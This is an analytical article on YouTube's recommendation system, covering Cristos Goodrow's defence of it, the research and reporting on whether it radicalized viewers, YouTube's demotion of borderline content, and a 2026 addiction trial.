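# Cristos Goodrow's defence of YouTube recommendations against the charge of radicalizing viewers

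## How YouTube chose videos, and why critics said it radicalized viewers (2011 to 2019)

YouTube's recommendation system is the software that picks the videos on a viewer's homepage and in the "Up next" panel beside the current video. It drives more viewing than search or channel subscriptions. Since 2016, critics have charged that it also radicalizes people, meaning that it shifts their beliefs, feelings and behaviour toward justifying conflict between groups. They describe a "rabbit hole", in which a series of recommendations leads viewers to steadily more extreme videos they never went looking for. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering who ran the teams behind YouTube's search and recommendations, has been one of the company's main representatives to have publicly disputed the charge.

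### From clicks to watch time

Goodrow has explained YouTube's recommendation system at length in a January 2020 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Cristos Goodrow*, and in a September 2021 post on YouTube's official blog. When the company began building the system in 2008, it was hardly personalized. It ranked videos by popularity and put them on one "Trending" page, so someone who mostly watched cooking got the same sports and music as everyone else. Few people watched the videos it recommended, and most viewing came from searches and links on other sites.

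YouTube measured popularity by views, and a click was enough to count as a view. Goodrow gives the example of a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights. The fan clicks on a thumbnail, finds a person in a bedroom talking about the match, gives up, and clicks on another video, only to find the same thing. Both videos still got a view. Counting clicks also rewarded misleading thumbnails. In a 2020 WIRED article available at VideoNuze, Clive Thompson described how uploaders used racy thumbnails to attract clicks from people who then left at once.

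In September 2011, some months after joining YouTube, Goodrow emailed its leaders that the goal, other things being equal, should be to increase watch time, the time people spend on a video. (John Doerr recounts this in the management book *Measure What Matters*; the blog essay *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences* quotes the email.) YouTube added watch time to its recommendation signals in 2012. Views immediately fell by 20 percent, but the company kept the change. Goodrow assumed that the time someone spends on a video is related, though imperfectly, to the value they get from it.

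In 2012 Shishir Mehrotra, then YouTube's vice president of product, set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, ten times the 2012 level. Susan Wojcicki, who became chief executive in 2014, later told Doerr that the goal had been "a religion at YouTube". Engineers pursued it through very small improvements. Shortform's *Marketing OKR Examples*, a summary of Doerr's chapter, reports 150 changes in 2016, each worth about 0.2 percent of watch time. If those gains simply compounded, they would come to roughly 35 percent. YouTube passed a billion hours a day on October 22, 2016, and Goodrow announced it the following February in YouTube's *You know what’s cool?* (2017).

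Watch time can also mislead, because people sometimes regret what they watched. Goodrow's example is channel-hopping late at night, ending up watching *Under Siege 2*, and wishing the next day to have gone to bed or read a book instead. So YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watch time". Since most people never fill in a survey, a machine learning model predicts the rating they would have given, and engineers check its predictions against real answers held back from its training. The system also uses shares, likes and dislikes.

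Much of the critics' evidence predates 2017 and comes from the period when the billion-hour goal guided recommendations. A YouTube spokeswoman told Mark Bergen of Bloomberg that a metric drawing on satisfaction surveys had guided recommendations since 2017 (*YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, 2019). Fortune reported in April 2019 that YouTube was developing a measure of "quality watch time" and had not decided how it would work.

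### Why a science viewer might see jazz

The software's target was watch time. To find candidate videos, it relied at first on collaborative filtering, which draws on the habits of other viewers. Goodrow told Fridman that YouTube records which videos the same person watches close together and uses those records to build a "related graph", in which videos that many people watch together lie near one another and the rest lie far apart. Videos in the same language end up together without anyone labelling them, as do sports videos and most music.

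Recommendations drawn only from a graph of near neighbours would soon bore people, so YouTube also looks for less closely related videos. It groups videos into clusters using an embedding, which gives each video a position in a mathematical space, and measures how likely the viewers of one cluster are to watch another, quite different one. If people who watch science videos turn out to like jazz more than backyard railroads, the system will occasionally recommend a jazz video to a science viewer, even one who has never played any jazz on YouTube. It can also compare individual viewers by looking for people with similar watch histories. When a video does well with a few people, the system recommends it to people a little like them, then to progressively less similar people until the response drops off.

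None of this requires the software to know what a video is about. Goodrow called YouTube's ability to analyse video content "somewhat crude": it could recognise soccer, but probably could not tell Manchester United from his daughter's team. That is harmless for jazz. But the same arithmetic that joins science to jazz will join self-help to far-right politics if enough people watch both, and on its own it has no means of telling that the two cases differ. (By 2021 Goodrow was adding that news might work differently, a reference to measures that YouTube introduced later.)

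### Chaslot's count

The strongest version of the charge does not depend on ill will at YouTube. Software that learns from whatever holds people's attention will promote extreme videos if those videos hold it, and collaborative filtering will pick out the viewers most likely to respond to them.

Guillaume Chaslot, a former engineer on the recommendation system, collected some of the early data behind this criticism. In *The Toxic Potential of YouTube's Feedback Loop*, Chaslot (2019) recalled that one of his main tasks in 2010 and 2011 was to increase the time people spent on the site, which seemed harmless then. Google fired him in 2013, citing his performance, but he maintains that he was fired for pushing too hard for changes. He then wrote a program that imitates a viewer. According to AlgoTransparency, the project he leads, the program searched for a candidate's name and then clicked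 the first recommended video six times in a row, which anybody could do by hand. It repeated this many times from an account with no viewing history and averaged the results.

Chaslot published his analysis a few weeks after the 2016 US presidential election. More than 80 percent of the recommended videos favoured Donald Trump, whether the search was for "Trump" or "Clinton", and he judged a large proportion of them to be divisive and fake news. Julia Angwin quotes the passage in The Markup's *Investigating YouTube’s Ideological “Rabbit Hole”* (2022).

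Opposite starting points led to the same tilt towards Trump, so the search term cannot explain it. But the count covers only what YouTube recommended to a program with no viewing history. Megan Brown, a researcher at New York University, told Angwin that such programs can reveal the system's default settings but not how people encounter recommendations in daily life. Goodrow says that for people who log in, even the "Up next" panel is "very, very personalized". The count also doesn't measure whether anyone watched the videos, and it lacks a baseline. If most of the popular election videos on YouTube favoured Trump, a system that merely followed popularity would have produced a high figure too. A video can also favour Trump without being extreme, and an average over many chains of clicks cannot show whether the sixth video was more extreme than the first, as it would be in a rabbit hole.

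### Tufekci's argument

Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist at the University of North Carolina, added the idea of escalation in *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer* (2018), the essay that made the charge famous. While checking quotations in videos of Trump rallies in 2016, Tufekci noticed that YouTube was recommending and automatically playing white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. Tufekci's argument from that experience combines observation with inference.

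| Step | What it rested on |
|---|---|
| Google sells advertising, so it earns more the longer people stay. | A fact about the business |
| Mainstream political videos led to more extreme ones, on the right and on the left. | Observed by Tufekci; the test of the left used a fresh account and videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders |
| Other topics showed the same pattern: vegetarianism led to veganism, jogging to ultramarathons. | Observed by Tufekci, without counts |
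| Outsiders found similar things on a larger scale. | Observed by others, including Chaslot and the Wall Street Journal |
| The software has learned that people are drawn to videos more extreme than those they started with. | Inferred |
| Viewers' tastes adjust, and they come to want stronger material. | Inferred, by analogy with a restaurant that serves ever more sugar and fat |
| With a billion or so users, YouTube may be radicalizing people on a vast scale. | Inferred |

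In the essay, Tufekci acknowledges that her central idea is a suspicion, complains that Google shares little data with independent researchers, and presents the outside findings as "first inklings of confirmation".

Tufekci's argument depends on an inference about what the software has learned. A system that maximizes watch time favours extreme videos only if they hold people longer than the alternatives, and her observations don't measure whether they do. Collaborative filtering could also explain what she saw. Some people who watch Trump rallies also watch white nationalists, so the two kinds of video are close together in the graph, and the system can recommend one after the other without any preference for the more extreme. Tufekci did not report how often recommendations went the other way, such as from ultramarathons back to jogging, which one would need to know to tell the two explanations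 apart.

The Wall Street Journal, working with Chaslot, found that YouTube often recommended far-right or far-left videos to people who watched relatively mainstream news, which bears directly on the charge that it radicalized viewers. Evidence from Jonathan Albright, a researcher at Columbia University, is less direct. He searched for "crisis actor", a phrase used by people who believe that the survivors of school shootings are impostors, and followed "Up next" recommendations into a network of some 9,000 conspiracy videos. Because he began with a conspiracy theorists' phrase, his finding shows how densely such videos link to one another, but not whether recommendations lead to them from ordinary news.

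### Caleb Cain

Kevin Roose found a viewer who had actually changed, which neither Chaslot nor Tufekci had done, and profiled him in The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019). Caleb Cain was a liberal who had dropped out of college in West Virginia, broke and depressed. Toward the end of 2014, YouTube recommended him a self-help video by Stefan Molyneux, a Canadian talk show host who mixed tips on dating and job interviews with attacks on feminism. Over the next two years Cain moved on to a set of right-wing entertainers. He watched nearly 4,000 videos in 2016, more than twice as many as the year before, and most came from far-right channels. After the election he went further and watched open white nationalists, though he told Roose that he never accepted Holocaust denial or the idea of a white ethnostate.

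Roose named three factors: Cain's alienation, the persuasive skill of the video makers, and YouTube's product decisions. The change to watch time suited people who already made long video essays and podcasts. A month later, YouTube let all video makers earn money from ads, which gave them a reason to make more videos. Roose added that neither decision was meant to help the far right, and that the software treated a white nationalist monologue the same as a cake icing tutorial.

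Roose also described Reinforce, a later version of the system that used reinforcement learning, a kind of AI training, to reward recommendations that kept people watching over the long run. A Google researcher said in February 2019 that Reinforce could "lead the users toward a different state" and called it YouTube's most successful launch in two years. YouTube disputed that ranking and said the system's purpose was accuracy. If the researcher's dating is right, Reinforce launched too late to explain Cain's conversion, which Roose regarded as complete by election night in 2016.

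Cain gave Roose his YouTube history, which contained more than 12,000 videos and 2,500 searches. This is much better evidence than memory alone, but the log goes back only to 2015, so the only evidence for the first recommendation is Cain's recollection. The log also doesn't show what else YouTube offered him at the time. In 2018, videos by left-wing creators who had borrowed the style of the right began to appear in Cain's recommendations. He watched them, at first to scoff, and eventually left the far right. Roose concluded only that YouTube "may have played a role" in steering Cain to the fringe, and that it could also steer people in very different directions.

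### The warnings inside YouTube

Two months before Roose's article, Bergen had reported on what YouTube's managers knew. He spoke to more than twenty current and recent employees, most of them anonymous. They described a company so intent on engagement (views, time spent and interactions) that it dismissed staff who warned about what some engineers called "bad virality". Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer at Google who spoke under his own name, left in 2016. Before leaving, he had proposed that YouTube keep videos that were close to breaking the rules on the site but stop recommending them. The head of YouTube policy received the proposal, and YouTube turned it down. In January 2019 the company adopted much the same idea.

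Around early 2018, another employee grouped videos of the "alt-right", the loose far-right movement around Trump, into an imaginary category, which ranked with music, sports and gaming in engagement. This is the closest the early record comes to a test of Tufekci's central inference, but it isn't one, because a category can be huge if it contains many videos or has devoted fans, even if its average video doesn't hold viewers longer than others do. The ranking also doesn't show how the viewers got there. A YouTube spokeswoman told Bergen that extreme content generally does not perform well on the site, and denied that the company put engagement above all else. Bergen's reporting is strong evidence of how managers weighed the risk, but much weaker evidence of how recommendations affected viewers.

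### Three claims in one

The charge that YouTube "radicalizes" viewers combines three claims that can be true or false separately. One is that a viewer can reach extreme videos by following recommendations. A record of what YouTube recommends is enough to show this, and by 2019 Chaslot, Tufekci, Albright and the Wall Street Journal had each produced a record of roughly that kind.

Another claim is that recommendations cause people to watch extreme videos they would not otherwise have seen. A record of recommendations is not enough to test this, because people also find videos by searching, subscribing to channels and following links from other sites. Goodrow told Fridman that when people say the algorithm did something, "it could be the viewers are doing that", and that the software mostly keeps track and reacts. A test would have to compare what people watched with what they would have watched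 under different recommendations, and Cain's history, however long, cannot provide that comparison.

The remaining claim is that watching such videos changes what people believe. This could be true even if recommendations were blameless, since a video found through search may persuade just as well. Recommendations could also send people to extreme videos every day without changing their beliefs, if those viewers already agreed or were unmoved. The early evidence for this claim was Cain's testimony and similar accounts. A proper test would measure viewers' beliefs before and after watching, and compare them with those of similar people who had not watched.

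## What Goodrow and YouTube answered (2019 to 2026)

In March 2019, two weeks after a gunman attacked mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and YouTube scrambled to block copies of the footage, the New York Times asked Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, about the "rabbit hole" of increasingly extreme recommendations. He called it "purely a myth" that the company deliberately promotes radical videos. According to TheWrap, he argued that extreme videos do not produce more engagement or watch time than other videos, and that the watch time they do produce earns little because many advertisers avoid them.

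The word "deliberately" made this claim easier to deny than Tufekci's, which did not depend on anyone's intentions. Mohan addressed her point about escalation by saying that while some recommendations may seem more extreme, others "skew in the opposite direction". Neither he nor Tufekci gave a count of each kind. He also acknowledged that a viewer could keep clicking from one extreme video to the next. He denied only that this was inevitable, which few of YouTube's critics had claimed.

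Bergen's Bloomberg investigation appeared days later. In the version that the Taipei Times (2019) printed, Bergen attributed the managers' inaction to "fear of throttling engagement", which is hard to reconcile with Mohan's claim that extreme videos did not particularly increase engagement. But Bergen's account is evidence only of what managers believed, and they may have been wrong. One person who had worked for Wojcicki said she would "never put her fingers on the scale".

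### How YouTube demotes a video

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend less "borderline content", its term for videos that come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were phony miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat, and blatant falsehoods about 9/11. The change covered less than 1 percent of the videos on the site and started with a very small set in the United States. The videos stayed up, so people could still find them by searching, and a channel's subscribers could still see them among their recommendations.

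YouTube had limited recommendations of certain videos before. According to Goodrow's 2021 post on the company's blog, it first used classifiers to keep racy and violent videos out of recommendations in 2011. In 2015, YouTube demoted sensational tabloid videos that were appearing on homepages. Misinformation is harder to classify than nudity, and YouTube's method for identifying it starts with human judgment.

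Evaluators around the world rate videos using public guidelines, and doctors help with medical claims. The evaluators judge whether a video is inaccurate, misleading, insensitive or intolerant, and whether it could cause harm. YouTube combines their answers into a score for how likely the video is to be borderline. A machine learning model learns to predict the evaluators' judgments, and YouTube applies it to every video on the site. The recommendation system demotes videos that the model classifies as borderline. A separate rating for expertise and reputation moves "authoritative" videos up when the subject is news or science.

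Goodrow told the Lex Fridman Podcast that neither people nor the model could do the work alone, because people cannot review billions of videos and the model has nothing to learn from until people have made some decisions. YouTube sends the same video to several evaluators to reduce the effect of individual bias, though it does ask them to be biased towards scientific consensus and demonstrated expertise.

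That instruction is clear enough for a video about curing cancer with orange juice, but much less helpful for politics, where there is no consensus. When Fridman raised Ayn Rand and communism, Goodrow replied that both were valid points of view and that YouTube was not choosing a side, only trying to make sure that the people arguing for them were credible. Much of the far right's output on YouTube was also political opinion and might contain no false statements, so an evaluator would have to mark it as intolerant or harmful instead.

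The model also scores a video only on its content, not on what the viewer watches next. Self-help videos like those Caleb Cain started with could pass all the evaluators' tests and still lead viewers towards videos that would fail them. And once a viewer subscribes to a channel, the demotion no longer applies. This exemption matters because later studies of real viewers found that subscribers did much of the watching on extremist channels.

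### Viewers or software

In January 2020, Goodrow argued to Fridman that viewers may be doing what people blame on the algorithm. He said that what outsiders call the algorithm is a collection of code, machine learning and rules of thumb "married with the behavior" of everyone who visits the site, and that it would stop working if nobody came to YouTube tomorrow.

This is a fair description of collaborative filtering, but it shows only that viewers are necessary. The software takes a connection that some people made and offers it to others who had not. Someone who follows such a recommendation has made a choice, but would probably never have faced it without the software.

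YouTube was unusually well placed to find out what people would have watched under different recommendations. Goodrow told Fridman that the company runs an A/B experiment before just about every change, giving some viewers the new version while others keep the old one. These experiments last from a week to months and measure hundreds of variables. Comparing the two groups separates the software's effect from the viewers' habits, which no outsider with a scraping program could do in 2020. In the interview, Goodrow described this method to explain how YouTube improves its product, but gave no results from it on extreme videos.

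### Do borderline videos hold attention?

The September 2021 post contains one number that looks like such a result. Goodrow wrote that when YouTube demoted "salacious or tabloid-type content", watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months, compared with having no limits. That is more than twice what a typical change achieved in 2016. It also counts against the simplest version of the critics' theory, that whatever grabs people's attention must increase watch time.

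But the number concerns tabloid videos, and Goodrow used it to answer a question about borderline ones. A celebrity scandal with a lurid thumbnail tends to win a click and then disappoint. The long video essays that Roose thought watch time had favoured tend to attract fewer clicks but hold viewers longer. Demoting tabloid videos could therefore raise watch time even if demoting those essays lowered it. Goodrow did add that YouTube had not seen evidence that borderline content is more engaging on average, but he gave no figure.

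His other example was the flat earth. People upload far more videos claiming that the earth is flat than that it is round, he wrote, yet the flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average. There are several problems with this:

- An average per video is silent about the total. Take some invented numbers: 1,000 flat-earth videos with 500 views each collect 500,000 views, while 100 round-earth videos with 2,000 each collect only 200,000.
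- YouTube had named flat-earth videos as a target for demotion in January 2019. By 2021 their low view counts were partly its own doing, so they are poor evidence of how the videos would perform if the system treated them like any others.
- The average covers everyone, and the charge is about a minority. Goodrow wrote that surveys show borderline content satisfies "only a very small portion of viewers". A personalized system is good at finding small portions of viewers. TheWrap recalled that the basketball player Kyrie Irving had blamed a YouTube rabbit hole for strengthening his belief in a flat earth, and the indifference of everybody else would not have helped him.

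Goodrow conceded in the post that someone may report being "very satisfied" by videos claiming that the earth is flat, but that this does not mean YouTube wants to recommend them. Valued watch time was meant to deal with videos that people regret, but a person who has come to believe a falsehood doesn't regret the video they learned it from, and may well give it five stars. So the signals that serve music and entertainment "can be overruled", he wrote, by the company's responsibility to society.

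He was right about this. YouTube therefore cannot answer the charge of radicalization by pointing to satisfied viewers, because a system that succeeded in radicalizing viewers would leave them satisfied too. The defence depends instead on the evaluators and the model that copies them.

Goodrow also repeated Mohan's argument about money. YouTube's advertising guidelines bar "lots of" borderline videos from earning, and many advertisers opt out of the rest, so each borderline view is a lost chance to sell an ad. This gives YouTube a reason to demote such videos, but it does not show that the software demoted them before anyone programmed it to, because Goodrow's list of signals includes clicks, watch time and survey answers but not advertising revenue. A video without ads can also keep someone on the site long enough to see ads on the next one.

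### What fell by 70 percent

YouTube's best-known figure, from December 2019, is an average 70 percent drop in US watch time of borderline content and harmful misinformation from "non-subscribed recommendations", which are recommended videos from channels the viewer does not subscribe to. Tubefilter (2019) reported the drop, along with more than 30 changes the company had made since that January. YouTube was then extending the system to eight more countries, including Britain, Brazil and Germany, and by March 2021 it covered every market.

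The 70 percent figure covers only borderline viewing that came from non-subscribed recommendations, though people often take it to mean that all borderline viewing fell by that much. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Americans watched 100 hours of borderline video before the change, 60 of them from these recommendations. A 70 percent cut reduces the 60 hours to 18. The other 40 hours, from subscriptions, searches and links on other sites, are unchanged, so the total falls to 58 hours, a drop of 42 percent. If recommendations had supplied only 20 of the 100 hours, the total would fall to 86. The drop would be smaller still if some viewers searched for what the system no longer showed them, as they might. Goodrow's post doesn't give the share of borderline viewing that came from recommendations before the change, so nobody outside YouTube can calculate the actual drop.

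The example also bears on his claim that borderline content "today" gets most of its views from sources other than non-subscribed recommendations. In the example, those recommendations supplied 60 percent of the hours before the change and 31 percent afterwards. The claim could therefore be true in 2021 but false for the period the critics wrote about.

Even the narrow figure warrants caution, because YouTube defines the category, runs the model that detects it and reports the result. If YouTube uses the same model to demote borderline videos and to count the hours people spend watching them, a video the model misses is neither demoted nor counted. YouTube also tightened its rules on hate speech and harassment in 2019, so some of the fall may come from videos it removed altogether.

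If the 70 percent fall is roughly right, though, it is hard to reconcile with what Goodrow told Fridman a month later. If the software had mostly been tracking what viewers were determined to watch, they would have found much of it again by other routes, and changing the recommendations would have made little difference to the total. YouTube presented the fall as a success in limiting the spread of harmful videos, which makes sense only if recommendations had been spreading them.

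### Half a percent of what?

Goodrow also wrote that consumption of borderline content from recommendations was "significantly below 1%", but he did not say what it was a percentage of. He probably meant all viewing on YouTube, since he stated the company's target that way: views of borderline content from recommendations should stay below 0.5 percent of overall views. Mohan also used the phrase "significantly below 1%" in February 2022, and Tubefilter (2022) took it to mean that fewer than one in a hundred views of borderline videos came from recommendations. If that were right, Goodrow's statement that such videos get "most" of their views elsewhere would be a strange understatement.

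The two readings are far apart. If recommended borderline videos made up 0.4 percent of all views, and borderline videos reached in other ways made up another 0.5 percent, recommendations would account for 44 percent of borderline viewing while remaining "significantly below 1%" of the whole. (These numbers are invented too.)

Half a percent is also a lot on YouTube's scale. People watch more than a billion hours a day there, so if views tracked watch time, the target would allow up to 5 million hours of recommended borderline video every day. The target may not have been demanding, either. In December 2019 YouTube had put borderline content from all sources at a fraction of 1 percent of American watch time, so a ceiling of 0.5 percent for the recommended part alone may have been close to the existing level. An average over the whole site also doesn't show how the hours are spread among viewers.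 YouTube could meet the target even if a few people saw these videos daily, as long as most people saw none.

Goodrow mostly described YouTube's remedy when he addressed the rabbit hole question of whether recommendations lead people to increasingly extreme content. He wrote that someone who watches a video about the COVID-19 vaccine will see Vox and Bloomberg in the "Up next" panel, along with unrelated things they like, such as a sketch from Saturday Night Live, and no misleading videos "to the extent that our system can detect them". This example covers an ordinary viewer on a subject that YouTube watches closely, and gives little information about what someone with a history of watching anti-vaccine videos would see. As evidence, he wrote that recent papers by outside researchers had concluded that recommendations were not steering viewers towards extreme content.

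### Goodrow in court

Goodrow next defended the system under oath, in a case about addiction rather than radicalization. A 20-year-old Californian, Kaley G.M., had sued YouTube and Instagram's owner, Meta, over harm to her mental health. "YouTube is not designed to maximise time," he told a Los Angeles jury in February 2026, according to The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction*. He said it was designed to give people the most value, and that if viewers had to scroll a lot, it had failed. Dinzeo (2026) reported in *YouTube VP defends design at Calif. addiction trial; youth ad-revenue study probed* that he maintained this on the second day. The plaintiff's lawyers challenged him with the billion-hour goal and internal documents, which one of them, Rachel Lanier, later reproduced for a Senate subcommittee. Her *Testimony of Rachel Lanier* (2026) includes a 2012 email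 that gives the aim as "not viewership, it's viewer addiction" and a 2016 presentation in which the team behind the main app aspired to make it "Addictive". Lanier chose these lines to win a case, and the email came from a discussion of an app for video makers. Even so, Goodrow's answer fits the system YouTube built around satisfaction surveys better than the earlier one, for which he had proposed watch time as the goal. In March the jury found both companies negligent, and YouTube said it would appeal, according to The New York Times (2026). The verdict concerned features that keep people watching, and the jury did not have to decide whether any of the videos were extreme.

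### Does YouTube still demote borderline videos?

YouTube probably still limits recommendations of borderline content, but it has become much vaguer about this. In January 2022, in a section on limiting low-quality content, YouTube's page on recommendations stated that the system would not proactively recommend a borderline video to anyone who did not subscribe to the channel. In September 2026 the corresponding page, YouTube's *Recommendations*, did not mention borderline content, the 70 percent fall or the 0.5 percent target. It referred instead to the "reputation and the quality of a channel", which help determine how, when and to whom YouTube shows its videos, and to external evaluators who help the company understand how an average viewer might perceive them. A YouTube help page from June 2026 lists the main signals, from watch history to satisfaction surveys, and borderline status is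 not among them. A YouTube page on harmful content still carried the old figures in June 2025, but YouTube had not updated them, and the page gave 2019 as the year of the fall.

YouTube's *Report March 2026* (2026), filed under the European Union's code on disinformation, shows that human evaluators still judge the quality of information, and that YouTube still trains its system on their judgments and applies the results to all videos. The report describes this mainly as a way to promote good information, though it also mentions "curbing the spread of harmful misinformation" in general terms. One commitment in the code lists "downranking, or not recommending" as possible measures against false information. YouTube's response to that commitment covers warnings, strikes and removals, and reports that 2,789 videos were removed in the EU for breaking its misinformation rules. It gives no figure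 for how much borderline video people watch through recommendations.

YouTube has also changed the rules that define "borderline" content. In 2023 it stopped removing false claims of fraud in past US presidential elections, and in 2024 it retired its separate COVID-19 rules, according to CBS News. In December 2024 it told moderators to leave up videos in the public interest even if as much as half of the content broke its rules, up from a quarter (Engadget, *YouTube now allows more harmful misinformation on its platform*). The Star's *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025) summed up the new instruction as favouring freedom of expression over the risk of harm. In September 2025 YouTube offered a way back to creators banned under the expired rules (AP, *YouTube to start bringing back creators banned for misinformation*), and that December it added public-interest exceptions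 to several published policies (Naidu, 2025, *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions*).

These changes affect what YouTube removes, and a company can host a video without recommending it. But borderline content is whatever comes close to breaking the rules without doing so, so loosening the rules changes which videos count as borderline. A video that YouTube would have deleted in 2019 may now count as borderline or as ordinary content, so any new percentage YouTube published would not be fairly comparable with the old ones. A video that breaks the rules but stays up under a public-interest exception is not borderline by YouTube's definition, and YouTube does not make clear on its current pages about recommendations whether the system demotes such videos.

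## The first large studies (2019 to 2021)

In September 2021, Goodrow wrote that "recent published papers" had found no steering towards extreme content. Outside researchers had by then been trying to measure such steering for about two years. They did not have YouTube's own records, so they used the comments under videos, the recommendations YouTube makes to a visitor without an account, and the browsing histories of a market research panel.

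### Commenters who moved to the far right

YouTube doesn't publish who watches what, but its comments are public, so Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) studied commenters in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*. They followed nearly 6 million people through 72 million comments on 349 channels. They labelled the 84 most extreme channels "alt-right"; these promoted ideas such as a white ethnostate. Another 112 were "alt-lite" channels, which entertained the same ideas but disowned white supremacy. A further 85 belonged to the "Intellectual Dark Web", academics and podcast hosts such as Jordan Peterson and Joe Rogan who discuss subjects like race and gender without necessarily holding extreme views. The other 68 were ordinary media channels, from Vox to GQ, used for comparison.

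About 40 percent of the people who commented on alt-right channels in 2018 had commented only on alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web videos in some earlier year. No more than 6 percent had started out commenting only on the media channels. Among people who commented only on alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web videos in 2017, and whom the team could still track a year later, about 12 percent, or more than 60,000 people, had gone on to comment on an alt-right video. The rate was around 5 percent for those who started with the media channels.

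In *Algorithmic Extremism* (2019), Ledwich and Zaitsev objected to using comments at all. Few viewers write them (one Peterson video had 4.7 million views and ten thousand comments), and some who do are only trying to provoke. Ribeiro and colleagues had partly addressed the concern about provocation by reading 900 randomly chosen comments from the three political groups, of which only five criticised the video. But they couldn't tell from this whether the majority of viewers, who don't comment, moved in the same way as the commenters.

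Even if they did, recommendations may not have caused the migration. Someone who commented on Peterson's videos in 2016 and a white nationalist's in 2018 may have clicked on a recommendation, or may have followed a guest from one show to another. These hosts often appeared together. Rogan, for example, interviewed the YouTuber Carl Benjamin, who debated the white supremacist Richard Spencer. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, argued that YouTube could remove its recommendations entirely and still be one of the largest sources of far-right propaganda online, according to CJR's *The YouTube 'radicalization engine' debate continues* (2020).

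The timing of the videos could also explain some of the pattern. Alt-right channels had published only a little over a fifth of their videos before 2016, compared with nearly 40 percent for alt-lite channels. A committed white nationalist who joined YouTube in 2014 would have found mostly milder videos to comment on, and later looked like a convert. The team also measured movement towards the alt-right but not away from it, so its figures don't show the net change. Ribeiro and colleagues called their results strong evidence that people were becoming radicalized on YouTube, but acknowledged that they had little insight into why.

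### What YouTube recommended to strangers

The same team also tested the recommendation software. From May to July 2019, without logging in, they collected more than 2 million video recommendations and some 14,000 channel recommendations, which YouTube listed on a channel's own page at the time. They then simulated a visitor who starts at one channel and follows five recommendations at random.

Starting from an alt-lite channel, the simulated visitor came across an alt-right channel about 4 percent of the time through channel recommendations and about 0.05 percent of the time through video recommendations. The lower figure matters more here because Goodrow and the critics were mostly arguing about video recommendations. Even that figure may be too high, because more than three quarters of the video recommendations led to channels outside the study, and the simulation did not let its visitor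 follow them.

Neither figure can explain why the commenters moved, however. They had moved by 2018, but the team collected the recommendations in mid-2019, after YouTube had begun demoting borderline videos.

Ledwich, an independent programmer in Brisbane, and Zaitsev, of the University of California, Berkeley, drew a much bolder conclusion from data with similar gaps. They studied 816 political channels, most with more than 10,000 subscribers. Three people each watched over 60 hours of video and labelled the channels. To estimate how often viewers saw a given recommendation, Ledwich and Zaitsev assumed that everyone who watched a video saw ten recommendations. If a video has 1,000 views and a fifth of its recommendations point to Fox News, Fox gets 2,000 "impressions". They then compared the traffic in each direction between groups of channels.

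Recommendations favoured mainstream outlets. Conspiracy channels sent 5.5 million more impressions to the "partisan right" than they received from it. Fox News received over half the recommendations within that group. The 37 "white identitarian" channels received almost no recommendations. Small socialist and social justice channels were also disadvantaged, which suggests that size and respectability mattered more than being on the right. Ledwich and Zaitsev concluded that YouTube's algorithm "actively discourages" visits to extremist content. They found partial support for only one of the four claims they tested, that viewers of radical videos are recommended similar videos.

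Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and others objected that the data came from an anonymous visitor and so left out personalization. According to CJR, Ledwich replied that much of the research behind the radicalization charge had also used anonymous data, partly because personalized data are so hard to get. He was right about that, as Chaslot's count shows, but his reply only weakens the critics' evidence and doesn't strengthen his own.

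Ledwich and Zaitsev answered more directly in their paper that it would be odd for YouTube to apply vastly different criteria to people who log in. But the same criteria could still give different results for people with different histories. In *A critique of “Algorithmic Extremism”*, McCann pointed out that such a system exists to tailor recommendations to the individual, and that the engineers' paper Ledwich and Zaitsev relied on describes how YouTube uses a person's watch history. McCann rewrote their abstract so that its conclusion covered only people who were new to the site, which is about as much as the data can support. Ledwich and Zaitsev had themselves noticed that recommendations became more finely tuned with each video watched, so they would be more finely tuned for someone well down a rabbit hole than for a new visitor.

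They also described the algorithm only in its "current state" in 2019, and some critics suggested that they found no radicalization because YouTube had already changed it. The paper is therefore weak evidence against Tufekci, who wrote in early 2018, and even weaker evidence against Caleb Cain's account of 2014 to 2016.

### Before and after the demotion

Testing whether the 2019 changes had made a difference required recommendations collected before YouTube announced them. Chaslot and two Berkeley researchers had been collecting these for *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020). Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, they took the newest video from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels and recorded its first 20 recommendations, also without an account. This produced 8 million recommendations, and a text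 classifier scored the most frequently recommended videos by their titles, descriptions, transcripts and comments. According to a human check, 78 percent of the videos it flagged were conspiratorial. It flagged 86 percent of the conspiratorial videos.

At the end of 2018, almost 10 percent of the recommendations were conspiratorial. The share began to fall steadily in April 2019 and reached 3 percent at the start of June, about 70 percent below its peak. YouTube reported a drop of the same size that December, but it measured hours watched rather than recommendations.

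The fall looks smaller when the researchers give more weight to recommendations from popular videos, which more people see. On that measure, the share peaked at about 6 percent, reached its low in May 2019 and then rose. By early 2020 it was only 40 percent below its level when YouTube announced the changes.

The details suggest that YouTube caused much of the fall, though some of it might have happened anyway because the count began during what the researchers called a "conspiracy boom". Ten channels had supplied more than a fifth of all conspiratorial recommendations before April 2019, and afterwards they supplied less than 0.5 percent. Flat-earth videos, miracle cures and 9/11 theories, the three examples in YouTube's announcement, rarely appeared, but videos about QAnon, the theory that a secret cabal runs the US government, still appeared. Five other channels, among them Fox News and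 the Science Channel, went from under 0.5 percent of conspiratorial recommendations to 25 percent. Most of these channels mixed conspiracy videos with legitimate ones, and Faddoul and colleagues inferred that YouTube was mainly selecting by channel.

This is the best outside support for YouTube's claim that it reduced recommendations of conspiracy videos. It also weakens the argument that those recommendations only reflected viewers' own choices, because in late 2018 YouTube was recommending conspiracy videos alongside ordinary news to a visitor with no history of watching them.

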